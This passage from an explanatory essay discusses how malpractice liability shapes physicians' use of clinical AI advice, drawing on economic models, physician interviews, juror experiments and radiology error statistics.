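They suggest that the algorithm should recommend the safe option less often when people are afraid to reject it. It could also answer "don't know" in uncertain cases, so the doctor would have no advice to contradict. Both ideas have drawbacks. With a higher threshold for flagging, some patients with bleeds would never be flagged. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more patients untreated when the model deferred to them than when they had no AI.

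Their model also assumes that people combine the evidence correctly. If radiologists give an AI's flags too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues' estimates suggest, some fear of being sued for dismissing a flag could partly correct the mistake. The correction is crude, though, because radiologists who already weigh flags properly would feel the same fear.

### Avoiding the model altogether

A doctor can also protect herself by never consulting the model. Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* models a physician who chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment and earns a fee for using AI. She cares about the patient, her income and her liability. The paper compares current law, under which only nonstandard care can make her liable, with a possible future rule under which she is liable for harm whenever she departs from the AI's advice.

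Under both rules, the physician sometimes uses AI when she is already nearly certain what to do, because she collects the fee and the AI is unlikely to contradict her. She may avoid it in harder cases, where its advice would help the patient but she might not want to follow it.

A more accurate AI can create more evidence against a doctor who overrules it. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that a nonstandard high dose is right for each of 1,000 patients, and she will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. If her confidence is justified, 50 of them will receive the wrong dose. An AI that is right 80% of the time would have recommended the standard dose for 40 of those 50, giving their lawyers evidence that would not exist if she had never used the AI. It would have supported her in the other ten cases. An AI that is right 96% of the time would have contradicted her in 48 cases and supported her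 in two.

Changing the liability rule doesn't reliably solve the problem. Dai and Singh find that making the AI's advice the new standard of care would encourage useful consultation for some patients and discourage it for others. Jurors in the chemotherapy experiments seem to apply something between the two rules, since they cared about both standard care and the AI's advice. In a hospital where the software reads every scan automatically, however, a radiologist can't avoid creating the evidence by choosing not to consult the AI.

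### What physicians say they would do

The mathematical models predict what doctors would do if they knew their legal risk. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI system that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them because following it might expose them to liability, although the results of the juror experiments would encourage the opposite.

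All ten physicians also feared that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking, and one said it would be "very tempting" to stop thinking about decisions on a busy day. Nine said they would look at the patient's information and consult their usual references before turning to the AI's recommendation. These answers come from only ten people, about a system they had never used, so they don't show how often doctors will defer to the AI in practice.

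In other interviews, doctors were unsure what the law expects of them. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, based on interviews in India and Singapore, a doctor in training thought that clinicians remain responsible "because we can choose to follow, or we can choose to override". A senior colleague thought that a hospital that made the advice mandatory would become liable instead. If both are right, a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits might prefer the advice to be mandatory.

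Mansi and Riedl cite research which found that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, and that changes in the law may not alter their perception of it. Two doctors in the same hospital, who would face the same jurors, could respond to a model differently. One who believes that courts protect standard care will ignore the model's unusual advice, while one who has heard about the bleed experiments may accept every flag.

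What clinicians do in practice doesn't suggest that fear of being sued has made them defer to models in general. In Walker and colleagues' trial, teams rejected about three-quarters of a specialist's recommendations to give children blood thinners, sometimes because they feared bleeding. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also did not seem to be protecting themselves only against missed findings, though no patient could sue them. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which just over half of breast imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress.

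### Records as a defence

Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A radiologist at one of those hospitals who dismisses a flag can't prevent a patient's lawyer from learning about it, so her best protection is a record of her reasoning. Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, also stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026).

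Physicians aren't sure that documenting their reasons will help. One physician interviewed by Mansi and Riedl feared that a lawyer would use her recorded reason for rejecting the AI against her. If she wrote that the advice conflicted with guidelines, the lawyer might ask which guidelines she meant and how well she knew them. None of the juror experiments tested whether a written reason reduces liability. The experiment on reading twice offers some indirect evidence that it could, since participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's flag. A radiologist could prove she had done this only if the software recorded her first reading before displaying the AI's result.

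She could also cite the model's error rate in her defence, but the strength of that defence depends heavily on which figure she uses. In the Moscow data, 293 of the models' 1,349 flags were false alarms, or about 22%. That is a poor defence for dismissing a flag, because the patient's lawyer can reply that the other 78% were real. But of the 305 flags that radiologists did not follow, 293 were false alarms, or 96%. This figure would show a jury that radiologists in those hospitals were nearly always right when they disagreed with a flag.

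A hospital can produce such a figure only if it has checked its past reversals, and the result may not help the doctor. In the first section's example with independent errors, the model was right in 69% of disagreements. If clinicians reversed its answer every time they disagreed, an audit would show that most of their reversals were mistakes, and the patient's lawyer could use that finding against the doctor before the jury.
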